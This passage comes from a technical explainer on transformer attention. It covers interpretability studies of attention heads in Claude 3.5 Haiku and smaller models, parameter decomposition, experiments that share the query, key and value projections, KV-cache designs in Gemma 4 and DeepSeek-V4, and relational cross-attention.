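The maps were similar across the languages in which verbs change with the subject, including some that are not closely related. The shared heads also divided their attention similarly between the pronoun, the verb's infinitive and the rest of the prompt. Languages such as Chinese, in which the verb does not change, had less similar maps. English was in between, and its third-person singular, where the verb takes an "-s", resembled the languages with changing verbs more than its other forms did.

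This is evidence that multilingual models reuse heads for agreement, but the prompts resemble a grammar exercise more than ordinary writing. Their layout was also nearly the same in every language, which could make the maps similar. The maps were less similar for Chinese and other languages without agreement, which suggests that layout isn't the whole explanation. However, when the correct verb is the same for both pronouns, there is less for copying a head's output to restore, so the lower similarity may only reflect noisier maps.

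### One head, three relations

A test of subject-verb agreement can show that a head carries the subject's number without showing what else the head does. Luger and colleagues looked at heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a wide range of text and found that the heads' general behaviour often differed from what a narrow task had suggested.

Earlier work studied an early-layer head that helps track line length by attending from each line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the head has two other common uses. The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so "1776" becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second token to the first. It also connects the parts of long words. In "interpretability", for example, it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

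Luger and colleagues collected the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The three uses formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs, so it is unlikely that the head handles split years as just another kind of split word. However, directions with a lot of variation may not affect the attention scores, and Luger and colleagues treat the analysis as a way to generate hypotheses. A stronger test, which nobody has yet done for this head, would replace it with three simpler heads and check whether together they reproduce its output.

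The bilinear score lets one head combine several relations. One term can match a three-digit ending with "1", another two parts of a word, and a third two line breaks. Most texts activate only one of these terms at a given token. The OV matrix can also write the results in different directions, so later layers can distinguish the relations from this head's output alone. A single neuron always writes in one direction, so if it responded to both years and line breaks, later layers would need other neurons to distinguish them.

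Splitting the attention score into feature pairs gave a natural explanation for the head's attention on years, in which the key has a "current token is 1" feature and the query has a feature for the three-digit ending. This suggests the head should work for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried all the years in the same prompt, it attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They do not explain the cutoff. Feature pairs can evidently explain individual examples without giving the exact rule a head follows.

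### One head, many features

The head that selects the answer to a multiple-choice question by matching "correct answer" features also has a wider use. None of the texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. In one, the model was classifying a text's sentiment, and in another it was following a conversation between two speakers. The key features marked some content as relevant, the query features indicated that the model was about to produce such content, and the OV matrix copied it.

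The features differed from case to case. For example, the query feature for multiple choice never occurred together with the key feature for sentiment. To find out whether the head treats the cases alike, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by $W_K$ and looked for other features that gave similar vectors. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, even though these were nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream. The same was true of the corresponding query features.

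A projection can bring perpendicular directions together by discarding the difference between them. Take

$$
f_1 = (1,0,0), \qquad f_2 = (0,1,0), \qquad W_K = (1,1,0)
$$

The features are at right angles, but $W_K f_1 = W_K f_2 = 1$, so a query gives them the same score. If $f_1$ marks the correct answer to a question and $f_2$ marks the speaker whose turn it is, the head can find either without a separate term for each. In the line-length head, by contrast, the features that behaved most like a feature for years were all about years.

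Luger and colleagues think the answer-selection head probably has a single function, but they examined only a few cases and have no description precise enough to test on new text. "Relevant content", for example, could describe what many copying heads attend to. The similarity of the two features' keys can also depend on the arbitrary matrix $A$ from the section on queries and keys, so comparing the scores the features get from the same queries would be a safer test.

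Whether this head holds one relation or several therefore depends on how broadly we define a relation. The line-length head more clearly holds several, because no useful single description covers years, parts of words and line breaks.

### Splitting the matrices into parts

Training need not keep each computation inside a single attention head. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore uses a method, adversarial parameter decomposition, that splits the weight matrices of a whole layer into simple parts, each of which can extend over several heads. The paper applies this method to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer.

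Each part is a rank-one matrix, so its output depends on only one direction in the residual stream. A query part, for instance, measures how far a token's vector extends in that direction and adds a proportional multiple of a fixed vector to each head's query. Each head has its own fixed vector, and if these are zero in all heads but one, the part belongs to that head alone. In the attention layer the researchers studied most closely, every query and key part acted on more than one head, though some were much larger in one head than in the others.

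A matrix can be split into rank-one parts in infinitely many ways, so the training has to select a useful split. The parts must add up to approximately the original matrix, and as few of them as possible should matter for any one token. A small network estimates how much each part matters at each token, from 0 to 1. The model must give nearly the same output when any combination of the parts that don't matter is removed or weakened.

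The requirement about combinations rules out some misleading solutions. If two parts cancel each other, removing both is harmless but removing either one alone is not, so a method that only tried removing both would wrongly discard them. The researchers cannot test every combination, so they try random ones and also search for the most damaging ones, which is why they call the method adversarial.

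The whole decomposition uses about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 matter at any one token. The second attention layer (layer 1) has 15 active query parts, 48 key parts, 226 value parts and 97 output parts. By this count, the values there depend on many more properties of a token than the queries do.

#### Pairs of query and key parts

The query and key parts also divide up the QK matrix. For head $h$, write

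$$
W_Q^h \approx \sum_c q_c^h\, r_c^T, \qquad W_K^h \approx \sum_d k_d^h\, t_d^T
$$

where $r_c$ and $t_d$ are the directions that the parts read, and $q_c^h$ and $k_d^h$ are the vectors they write to the head's query and key. The model uses rotary encoding, so a rotation $R$ that depends on the distance between the tokens comes between the two. The score before scaling is then approximately

$$
\sum_{c,d} (r_c \cdot x)\,\big(q_c^h \cdot R\, k_d^h\big)\,(t_d \cdot y)
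$$

The outer factors, which are the same in every head, measure whether the attending token $x$ has what the query part reads and whether the other token $y$ has what the key part reads. The middle factor gives the strength of the match in head $h$ at a given distance. With 15 query parts and 48 key parts, layer 1 has 720 possible pairs. The researchers calculated the strength of each match from the weights, and used text only to find out whether each pair usually raises or lowers the score.

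#### Attention to the previous token

Removing query part 316, the component of $W_Q$ mentioned in the earlier section on composition, weakens attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. This part acts mostly together with key part 329. The query part matters at 96.7 percent of tokens and the key part at 99.8 percent, so the pair hardly depends on what the words are. In the head that attends most strongly to the previous token, and in several others, the pair's contribution to the attention score is largest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

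The researchers removed the layer's query parts one at a time, and only removing part 316 noticeably changed the average attention at each distance. But part 316 also works with key parts other than 329, so removing it tests more than one pair. To test that pair alone, they subtracted only its contribution from the scores and recomputed the attention weights. Attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head that had given them a moderate or large share.

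Key part 119, another partner of query part 316, responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words such as "and". Together they make heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary from head to head. Query part 316 therefore contributes to two relations, and the key part determines which one applies. The evidence for attention to boundaries comes from the strength of the match and from example texts, without a separate test on the model's output.

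#### "It" followed by a form of "to be"

Query part 308 is more selective, responding to forms of "to be" and related verbs such as "seems" and "remain". Key part 218 responds to the word "it". Together they make the verb attend to an earlier "it", as in "it is" or "it seems". Nearly all of this attention is in one head, with a little in a second.

Part 308 responds to these verbs in most contexts, but removing it usually matters only when a word such as "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. In "he was excited", for example, the part responds to "was", but removing it makes little difference because no key matches this part of the query. Key part 485, which responds mainly to "there", provides a second match for phrases such as "there is".

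The two heads match words more than grammatical structure. They can connect a verb late in a text with an unrelated "it" several words earlier, even in a different sentence. The heads may be too early in the model to determine which "it" is the subject, or the model may be too small to learn a better rule.

The evidence for this pair is also weaker than for attention to the previous token. The researchers measured the strength of the match and used their estimates of where each part matters, which come from training that removes parts in many combinations. They did not remove this pair separately and measure the effect.

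#### How complete the decomposition is

When the researchers kept only the parts that their method marked as important, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached losses in that range after only 8 to 12 percent of its training. A carefully chosen combination of the parts marked as unimportant can also seriously damage the model's predictions. After 20 rounds of searching for such a combination, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 160 rounds it was 25. The researchers say that complete resistance to such searches would not be desirable. The parts therefore describe the model only approximately, so direct tests such as the one on the previous-token pair are especially valuable.

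### Whether one relation can span several heads

Before this decomposition, preliminary experiments on an 18-layer transformer, described by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues in *Progress on Attention*, gave indirect evidence that heads share work. They trained a replacement with 100,000 features for an attention layer. Each feature detects something at one token and moves it to other tokens, using its own mixture of the original heads' attention weights. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features connected seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

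Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence that features extend over several heads. However, we would expect some loss of accuracy from limiting each feature to a single head, because a feature that can use any mixture of heads is more flexible. This difference in flexibility is a weaker explanation for the less coherent features. Their method also reused the original attention weights, so it could not show which token properties a set of heads was matching together.

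Jermyn and colleagues also tried to rebuild the attention weights from rank-one matches between queries and keys, but could not do so accurately with a reasonable number of matches. About a thousand matches contributed nearly all of the reconstruction, and these resembled induction heads. Some linked surnames, words for directions, or syllables in words beginning with C or K. The failure may mean that many relations need more than one dimension, although the group could not rule out a problem with its training method.

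In the later work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, suspect that some attentional features span several heads but say they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". This seems to conflict with the previous-token pair, which the 67-million-parameter model demonstrably uses in several heads.

But the two claims concern different things. Luger and colleagues want an example that is hard to understand from any single head and becomes clear only from several heads together. They exclude a group of heads that together determine where to break a line, because each head can be understood on its own. The previous-token pair fails for the same reason, since a single head's attention map is enough to show attention to recent tokens. The pair that detects "it" is mostly in one head, so it doesn't qualify either.

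*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes a similar distinction. It describes a computation as distributed over heads, and reserves the term "attention head superposition" for layers that perform more computations than they have heads. Both claims can therefore be true, and a large model may still contain the kind of example that Luger and colleagues are looking for.

A single head can be too small a unit for describing a relation, as the previous-token pair shows, or too large, as the line-length head shows. Several heads share a rule about where to attend, but each has its own OV matrix, so together they could let the layer copy more information from the previous token. The measurements only weakly support this idea. The directions these heads read overlap about as much as random ones would, or slightly less, and the directions they write to overlap slightly more than random ones would.

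## Models trained with fewer projections

The evidence so far comes from models with three separate projections. Researchers can also train models in which two or all three projections share a matrix, and measure how much worse they perform. In *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, Kayyam, Madan Gopal and Lewis (2026) compared three such versions with ordinary transformers. In one, $W_K = W_V$, so a token's key is also its value. In another, $W_Q = W_K$. The most restricted version uses a single matrix for all three. Every version keeps a separate output projection.

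### The cost in language models

Kayyam and colleagues trained language models with about 300 million parameters on roughly 10 billion tokens of general text. Each model had 20 layers with 16 heads per layer.

| Projections | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity, training text | Perplexity, held-out text | Increase on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 305.5 | 5.64 | 5.11 | – |
| Keys and values shared | 284.5 | 5.58 | 5.27 | 3.1% |
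| Queries and keys shared | 284.5 | 5.66 | 5.36 | 4.9% |
| One matrix for all three | 263.6 | 7.23 | 6.41 | 25.4% |

Using one matrix for queries, keys and values clearly hurts performance. The gap between the standard model and the one with shared keys and values is small for an experiment that reports no repeated runs, and the shared model did slightly better on the training text. The restricted models are 7 or 14 percent smaller, so part of their drop in performance may come from having fewer parameters.

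In models with 1.2 billion parameters, sharing keys and values raised perplexity from 5.00 to 5.13, or 2.5 percent. Kayyam and colleagues suggest that sharing may harm larger models less, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. They did not train the other two versions at the larger size. In a separate evaluation of the 1.2-billion-parameter models, sharing keys and values raised perplexity by 5.4 percent for texts of 512 tokens and 2.2 percent for texts of 2,048.

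For comparison, quadrupling the standard model's size lowered its perplexity by only 2 percent. The larger models trained on no more text than the smaller ones and were probably far from fully trained.

On five multiple-choice tests, the standard model averaged 36.4 percent and the one with shared keys and values averaged 36.0 percent. Guessing would score about 35 percent, so neither model had learned enough for the tests to measure the effect of sharing. Kayyam and colleagues nevertheless take the similar scores as a sign that sharing does little harm in practice.

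*Keyless Attention* (2026) reports a similar increase in perplexity for a model without a key projection, which matches queries with values through an extra matrix in each head. Its perplexity was 25.80, 3.9 percent higher than the 24.83 of a standard model.

### What each kind of sharing rules out

Sharing keys and values restricts a head less than one might expect. Suppose the key and value projections of an ordinary head read the same directions of the residual stream. Then $W_V = B W_K$ for some invertible matrix $B$, and

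$$
W_O W_V x = (W_O B)\, W_K x
$$

The head could therefore use its keys as values, and the output projection could convert them, without changing the attention scores. With a head dimension of 64, the head would lose only the ability to read one set of 64 directions for matching and a different set for the information it passes on.

The head from "dogs chase cats" reads "noun" for its keys and "canine" and "feline" for its values. A head with shared keys and values can do the same job if its head dimension is 3:

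$$
W_K = W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0&4&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}
$$

"Dogs" now has the vector $(1,1,0)$ as both its key and its value. The query at "chase" is $(4,0,0)$, with zeros for the species entries, so the score before scaling is still 4. (Multiplying $W_Q$ by $\sqrt{3}$ would offset the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$.) The output projection drops the first entry and writes the other two to "canine subject" and "feline subject". The model can use the same vector to find the subject and to describe it, because $W_Q$ and $W_O$ use different parts of it.

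A larger head dimension cannot make up for shared queries and keys in this way, because the QK matrix stays symmetric.

With one matrix for all three projections, a head also can't ignore the species when it looks for a noun, because everything in the value affects the score. Tokens tend to score highly when they resemble the attending token in the directions that the head passes on, so the head mostly returns information that the attending token already has. This may be why the loss is so much larger than the combined losses from the two milder kinds of sharing.

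### Lists of digits and images

Symmetric attention did well in Kayyam and colleagues' other experiments, none of which used a causal mask. In one set, small transformers had to reverse a list of digits, sort it, swap its two halves, copy it or subtract each digit from 9. Average accuracy was 85.1 percent with separate projections, 85.4 percent with shared queries and keys, 85.0 percent with shared keys and values, and 78.0 percent with one matrix for all three.

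Most of these tasks hardly test whether a model needs one-way relations. Reversing a list of eight digits requires positions 1 and 8 to get each other's digits. Swapping the halves also pairs up positions, while copying and subtracting need no information from elsewhere in the list. Sorting is the exception, and the standard model was marginally the best at it, with 97.1 percent against 96.7 percent for shared queries and keys.

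Kayyam and colleagues also tried adding a term to the scores that depends on both positions, which lets a model with shared queries and keys score a pair differently in each direction. The term raised that model's average to 87.0 percent, mostly by making it better at swapping halves, and raised the one-matrix model's average to 82.3 percent.

In image classification, the most restricted model sometimes scored higher than the standard model. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, it scored 37.6 percent and the standard model 36.3 percent. On TinyImageNet, with 200 classes, the scores were 26.6 and 22.9 percent. Image patches do not come one before another as words do, so symmetric scores may suit images better than text. But these are low scores from models trained from scratch on small datasets, and having fewer parameters may have reduced overfitting. Kayyam and colleagues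 say that longer training could close the gap on TinyImageNet.

### Direction and self-attention

Kayyam and colleagues explain the language results by arguing that sharing queries and keys breaks the directionality that next-token prediction needs. That is a strong description of a 4.9 percent loss. The causal mask already gives attention a direction, as they point out when explaining why they did not add the position term to their language models.

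Using the same matrix for queries and keys removes flexibility that next-token models use, because it forces the QK matrix to be symmetric. When these models have separate query and key matrices, they learn QK matrices that are far from symmetric.

Another likely cause of the loss is that shared projections make tokens attend to themselves. A token can score the previous token above itself only if the previous token's projected vector is longer than its own. A head that always attends to the previous token would therefore need each projected vector to be shorter than the one before it. This would make it hard to build a sharp previous-token head, which the simple induction head depends on.

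An older experiment supports this explanation. *Reformer* (2020) describes three-layer models with shared queries and keys, in which the keys were scaled to length 1 and tokens could attend to themselves only when nothing else was available. These models did no worse than ordinary ones on images or on enwik8, a collection of Wikipedia text, and seemed to learn slightly faster on enwik8.

Kayyam and colleagues also noticed the strong self-attention, but found no consistent improvement from rescaling the self-scores or adjusting the softmax. Blocking self-attention in their 300-million-parameter model would test more directly how much of the 4.9 percent comes from lost direction.

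### Whether keys and values are redundant

Kayyam and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why sharing keys and values hurts performance so little. The value projection may matter less than people assume, or the key projection may have enough capacity to serve as both. As evidence that the key and value projections overlap, they report that $W_K$ and $W_V$ have a cosine similarity of 0.73 in their standard models. $W_Q$ has a similarity of 0.42 with $W_K$ and 0.31 with $W_V$.

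These similarities depend on an arbitrary choice of basis for the queries, keys and values. Reversing the sign of every entry in $W_V$ and $W_O$ leaves the model's function unchanged, but it changes a similarity of 0.73 between the entries of $W_K$ and $W_V$ to −0.73. The similarity therefore doesn't measure whether keys and values contain the same information, though a similarity as high as 0.73 would still need explaining, because two independent random matrices of this size have a similarity near zero.

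Kayyam and colleagues also report that the two matrices have similar effective ranks, 687 and 702 out of 1,024. Effective rank roughly counts the directions a matrix uses, so two matrices can have similar effective ranks even if they use different directions. A better test would compare, head by head, which directions of the residual stream the two projections read. Changing the basis does not affect this comparison.

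*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that key and value projections are not redundant. During training, the key projections of different heads in a layer come to use increasingly similar subspaces, while the subspaces of their value projections stay nearly perpendicular. If each head's key and value projections used the same subspace, both would show the same pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing half of the heads' values with linear predictions from other heads lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 4.3 percentage points, a larger drop than the same replacement caused for keys. Models that have both projections thus seem to use them differently, even though a model trained with only one can learn to work without the other.

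### Attention without value and output matrices

He and Hofmann (2023), in *Simplifying Transformer Blocks*, removed the value and output projections altogether, but from a modified transformer. In an ordinary model, an attention layer adds its output to the residual stream. In theirs, the output replaces the stream vector, so the attention layer must also preserve what the token already contained. They therefore replaced the matrix of attention weights $A$ with

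$$
\alpha I + \beta A - \gamma C
$$

where $I$ makes each token attend only to itself, $C$ is what $A$ would be if all scores were zero, and the model learns $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. At the start of training, the last two terms cancel and each vector passes through unchanged.

In an 18-layer model trained on program code, He and Hofmann fixed the value and output matrices to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The final loss was 1.178, against 1.194 when both matrices were learned. In most layers, the learned matrices moved towards the identity during training. The exception was the first layer's value matrix, which He and Hofmann kept in their final design because it helped very slightly. A BERT-style model of this design scored 78.4 on the GLUE language tests. A standard model with 19 million more parameters scored 78.9, a difference within the variation between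 runs.

Even without these matrices, each head passes on a different part of each token's vector. If 12 heads divide a vector of 768 entries equally, the first head passes on entries 1 to 64, the second passes on entries 65 to 128, and so on. The feedforward layers can learn to put information in the entries that a suitable head passes on.

Kayyam and colleagues cite this work to support the idea that values matter less than people assume. But when He and Hofmann let the attention layer add to the residual stream again, the result reversed, and the learned matrices did better than the identity. Their original result is therefore little evidence about the value projection in ordinary transformers. They also tested only models with 100 to 300 million parameters.

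More generally, a model that trains well without a matrix shows that other parts can take over its work, not what the matrix does in a model that has it. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) provides an extreme case, proving that for almost every choice of weights, a transformer block without normalisation is equivalent to one with a matrix fewer. The basic idea is a change of coordinates. If the query matrices of all the heads together form an invertible matrix $W_Q$, one can describe each token by $x' = W_Q x$. The queries are then the entries of $x'$ itself, and the keys are

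$$
W_K x = (W_K W_Q^{-1})\, x'
$$

The query matrix is gone, but the attention scores are exactly the same. Researchers have to intervene on an existing model to find out what a projection does in it.

### Sharing between heads

Developers share projections mainly to save memory. When a model generates text, the program running it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache. The program doesn't store queries because it uses each one only once, so sharing one projection between queries and keys would not make the cache smaller.

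Most current designs reduce the cache by sharing keys and values between heads. *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) gives the sizes for a layer with $H$ heads, a head dimension of $d$ and $T$ stored tokens:

| Design | What the heads share | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention | Nothing | $2THd$ |
| Grouped-query attention | One key and one value per group, with $G$ groups | $2TGd$ |
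| Multi-query attention | One key and one value for all heads | $2Td$ |

In multi-query attention, every head compares its own query with the same keys and takes a weighted average of the same values. Heads can still attend to different tokens because their query matrices differ, and produce different outputs because their output matrices differ.

Latent attention, which DeepSeek-V2 uses, stores one compressed vector per token instead. In the form given in *GQLA* (2026), leaving aside a small extra key for position, the computation is

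$$
c = W_D\, x, \qquad k = U_K\, c, \qquad v = U_V\, c
$$

Keys and values both depend on the compressed vector $c$, but $U_K$ and $U_V$ can select different information from it. A head therefore still has separate key and value projections, $U_K W_D$ and $U_V W_D$.

The results from Kayyam and colleagues suggest that keeping keys separate from values matters more than giving each head its own keys and values. In their 300-million-parameter model, multi-query attention, in which all heads share one set of keys and one set of values, raised perplexity by 1.5 percent. This was half the increase from using each head's keys as its values, even though multi-query attention's key and value matrices have only 128 rows per layer in total, compared with 1,024 for the shared matrix in the other design. At 1.2 billion parameters, the increases were 1.1 percent for multi-query attention and 2.5 percent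 for using keys as values. Combining the two methods, so that one vector serves as key and value for every head, raised perplexity by 4.2 percent.

### Current models that use one vector as key and value

At least two recent families of open models use the same vectors as keys and values. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes reusing keys as values in the global attention layers, which can attend to the whole text, in all Gemma 4 models except the two smallest, E2B and E4B. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card confirms that the global layers have "unified Keys and Values".

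In the 31B model, this applies to only 10 of the 60 layers. The others attend to the latest 1,024 tokens. Bainsla (2026), in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*, gives the exact computation in the global layers:

$$
v = \text{norm}(W_K x), \qquad k = R\,(w \odot v)
$$

Here "norm" rescales the vector to a standard length, $w \odot v$ multiplies each entry of $v$ by its own learned factor, and $R$ is a rotary encoding that rotates 128 of the 512 entries. The key therefore differs from the value, but it can be calculated from the value and the token's position. A program needs to store only the 512 entries of the value and the 128 rotated entries of the key, which is 640 numbers instead of 1,024. This is the 37.5 percent saving the technical report gives. According to Bainsla, the open-source programs for running the model still stored both vectors in full.

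Gemma 4's values contain no rotation, which is consistent with the results of two smaller studies. *Memory Attention* (2026) reports that models that build each value from the key plus a learned vector for the token's identity did better with keys taken before rotation than after it. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) reports that rotating the shared entries reduced quality even when the model undid the rotation before using them as values.

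DeepSeek-V4 goes further in sharing keys and values but handles position differently. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, describe two kinds of attention layer, both of which compress the vectors of several neighbouring tokens into one entry. Each entry $c_j$ is both key and value for all heads. Rotary encoding applies to 64 of its dimensions, so the weighted sum of the values would carry the absolute positions of the entries. To prevent this, the model rotates the result back by the position of the attending token. For one pair of dimensions with rotation speed $\theta$, this gives

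$$
R(-i\theta) \sum_j a_{ij}\, R(j\theta)\, c_j = \sum_j a_{ij}\, R\big((j-i)\theta\big)\, c_j
$$

In these dimensions, unlike in standard rotary attention, what an entry contributes depends on its distance from the attending token.

These models show that large, capable systems can work with shared keys and values, but each also differs from its predecessors in many other ways, so they do not show how much, if at all, the sharing hurts performance. DeepSeek-V4 also does some of its matching with keys that are not used as values. In one of its two kinds of layer, a smaller scoring system with its own queries and keys selects which compressed entries a token may attend to. The selected entries then serve as both keys and values.

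## How far the projections separate relations from word meaning

By construction, an attention head chooses where to attend separately from what it passes on. This is one meaning of the popular claim that queries and keys hold the relations between words and values hold what the words mean. The claim can also mean that keys and values contain different kinds of information, which is false as a general rule, or that attention gives later layers information about how two words are related. Ordinary attention doesn't provide this information automatically, and some researchers have redesigned it for that reason.

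### Choosing a source and choosing its content

The contribution of token $j$ to the vector at position $i$ is

$$
a_{ij}\; W_O W_V\, x_j
$$

which is one number multiplied by one vector. Within a head, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only the number, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect only the vector.

In a model where $W_K = W_V$, changing the shared matrix affects both the weight and the vector. A head can still adjust either one separately, because $W_Q$ affects only the weight and $W_O$ affects only the vector.

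None of this determines what kind of information either side uses, because all three projections read the same residual stream vectors.

### What keys and values contain

The relation that a head matches is in the QK matrix, which pairs properties of the attending token with properties of the other token. A key can't contain the relation, because $W_K$ computes each key from one token's vector and a relation involves two tokens. In "dogs chase cats", the key for "dogs" encodes "noun", which is a property of "dogs". Earlier layers can add facts about neighbouring words to a token's vector, such as "comes after Aunt", but $W_V$ can extract those facts as easily as $W_K$ can.

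Keys often encode meaning. In Llama 3.1-8B, the keys of some heads encode whether a word names a fruit, and those of others encode what a box contains. The answer-selection head in Claude 3.5 Haiku uses keys that mark the correct answer, and the "it" detector in a much smaller model uses keys that identify a single word. Values often carry grammatical information. In Pythia-1B, a verb receives its subject's number, singular or plural, through the value and output projections.

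Models that use one vector as both key and value add weaker evidence against a division of labour between keys and values. In experiments by Kayyam and colleagues, their perplexity was only about 3 percent higher than that of models with separate projections, so a model doesn't need to keep a word's grammatical role apart from its meaning. But a shared vector can hold the two in different directions, so this result doesn't rule out a division of labour in models with separate projections, although the contents of those models' keys and values do rule it out.

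### A head that opposes countries to their own cities

A head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku provides the clearest case of a learned relation that differs from similarity. Luger and colleagues saw that it mostly attends between places, people and sports teams. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. In sentences they then wrote themselves, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi but not to Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid.

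A test of this pattern used 185 generated sentences, each listing five cities and stating that all are in a certain country, when one is elsewhere. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the cities' locations had not affected the head's attention, the foreign city would have received the most attention about 20 percent of the time.

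The reversal comes from the query and key projections. In the residual stream, a country's vector and those of its own cities are somewhat similar, with a mean cosine of +0.17 (cosine is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it ranges from −1 to 1). After the projections, the country's query and the keys of its own cities have a mean cosine of −0.47, compared with +0.01 for the keys of cities in other countries.

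Luger and colleagues subtracted the average query from each country's query and the average key from each city's key before comparing them. Subtracting the average key removes an amount that is the same for every city, which the softmax would cancel anyway. Subtracting the average query removes any preference for certain cities that doesn't depend on the country. This leaves only the preference that depends on the particular pair. The size of the −0.47 depends partly on the arbitrary matrix $A$ from the section on queries and keys, but $A$ can't change the sign of any single comparison because it leaves all dot products the same.

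A small invented example shows why lowering the scores of a country's own cities is enough. Suppose "Spain" and every Spanish city contain a "Spain" feature, and the QK matrix has −4 where that feature meets itself. "Spain" then scores each of its own cities −4 and a foreign city 0. With four Spanish cities and one foreign city, and leaving out the other words, the foreign city gets

$$
\frac{e^0}{e^0 + 4e^{-4}} = \frac{1}{1.073} = 0.93
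$$

of the weight. The head does not have to recognise the foreign city as foreign. That city stands out because the scores of the others are lower.

A shared feature can lower a head's attention score only if $W_Q$ and $W_K$ differ. If they were equal, the feature's match with itself would be a squared length, which is never negative.

A relation such as "does not belong here" can't be separated from what the words mean, because the head can pick out the foreign city only if the cities' vectors contain information about where they are. That information affects the model through the query-key match.

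#### The Zambia test

The pattern also helped explain a puzzling case in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word, "a". An earlier head had written features for Zambia at the position of "a", taking them from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it fell to 0.10.

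With the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27, well above the result for Zambia but far below the 0.87 for Ivory Coast. The attention here therefore depends only partly on whether the two countries differ. Its direction also differs from that in the test sentences, because here the word that doesn't fit is the one attending.

Luger and colleagues think that they have isolated part of what this head does with places, and that this part may not be cleanly separable from the rest. The head is also active on some texts that don't involve places, and in others it connects places in the same region with no odd one out.

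### Whether later layers receive the relation

When the token for a country attends to the token for a city, the country's vector receives what the OV matrix takes from the city's vector, multiplied by the attention weight. It does not receive the query, the key or the properties that matched, so attention passes later layers no direct record of why the country attended to that city.

The same is true in the worked example. "Chase" receives 0.98 in the entry for "canine subject", but $W_O$ writes to that entry whenever the head attends to a canine word, whether or not that word is a subject. If the same head also made adjectives attend to nouns, "fierce" would get a "canine subject" too. The entry means "subject" only as long as the head attends to nothing but subjects, so the relation is implicit in which head wrote the information.

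The softmax also discards the absolute level of the scores, keeping only the differences between them. Its output therefore can't show whether the top-scoring key matched the query well or only better than the other keys did.

An attention sink can restore some of this information. Suppose the only alternative to a token is a sink with a score of 0 and a value of zero. A token with score $s$ then gets the weight

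$$
\frac{e^s}{e^s + 1}
$$

which is 0.95 for a score of 3 and 0.05 for a score of −3. How much the head writes now depends on how good the match was. If the head always writes in the same direction, later layers can read that direction as the answer to a yes-or-no question about the two words. The concordance and discordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku produce a similar signal when they match "banana" with a colour.

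An ordinary transformer can thus pass a relation to later layers, but it has to learn to reserve a head, or part of a head's output, for this.

### Replacing values with symbols

In *Abstractors and Relational Cross-Attention*, Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023) argue that self-attention entangles relations with the features of individual objects. They regard the attention scores as relations and the values as object features, and a head's output multiplies the two and adds up the results. A model therefore needs many examples, they say, to learn a rule that depends only on relations.

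Their remedy, relational cross-attention, keeps the queries and keys but replaces each value with a symbol, a vector that identifies a token without describing it:

$$
\text{head}_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\, s_j
$$

In the simplest version, $s_j$ is a learned vector for position $j$ and is the same whatever word is there.

In "red blue red", a head that matches identical words makes the third word attend equally to itself and to the first word. An ordinary head whose values encode word identity returns "red", which the third word already contained. With symbols as values, the head returns $\tfrac12(s_1 + s_3)$, which records that the third word matches the first. "Cat dog cat" gives the same output, while "red blue blue" gives $\tfrac12(s_2 + s_3)$. A later layer can learn the difference between the two patterns from a few words and apply it to any other words.

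Symbols can also depend on the distance between the two tokens or on the token's content. In the content-based version, which Altabaa and colleagues call symbolic attention, the model compares each token with a set of learned vectors and retrieves a mixture of symbols from a fixed library. They acknowledge that this reintroduces some information about the word.

They also made the softmax optional. Without it, the strength of a match directly scales the output, so the output for a token with no good match can be close to zero.

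#### Tests on order, cards and sorting

One experiment used 64 random vectors with a hidden order. Models trained on half of the 4,096 possible pairs, then had to predict which vector came first in pairs they had not seen. A model with relational cross-attention learned the task. CoRelNet, an earlier relational network, could not learn it at all with one matrix shared by both vectors, but could with a separate matrix for each. This directly demonstrates why a one-way relation needs separate query and key matrices.

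Another experiment used the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if each of four attributes, such as colour and shape, is either the same on all three or different on all three. Relational cross-attention, here with a shared matrix and no softmax, learned to recognise sets much better than the alternatives. CoRelNet stayed at 50 percent accuracy, the level of guessing, but improved somewhat when the researchers removed its softmax. Whether two cards have the same colour doesn't depend on the third card, but the softmax makes each score depend on the others.

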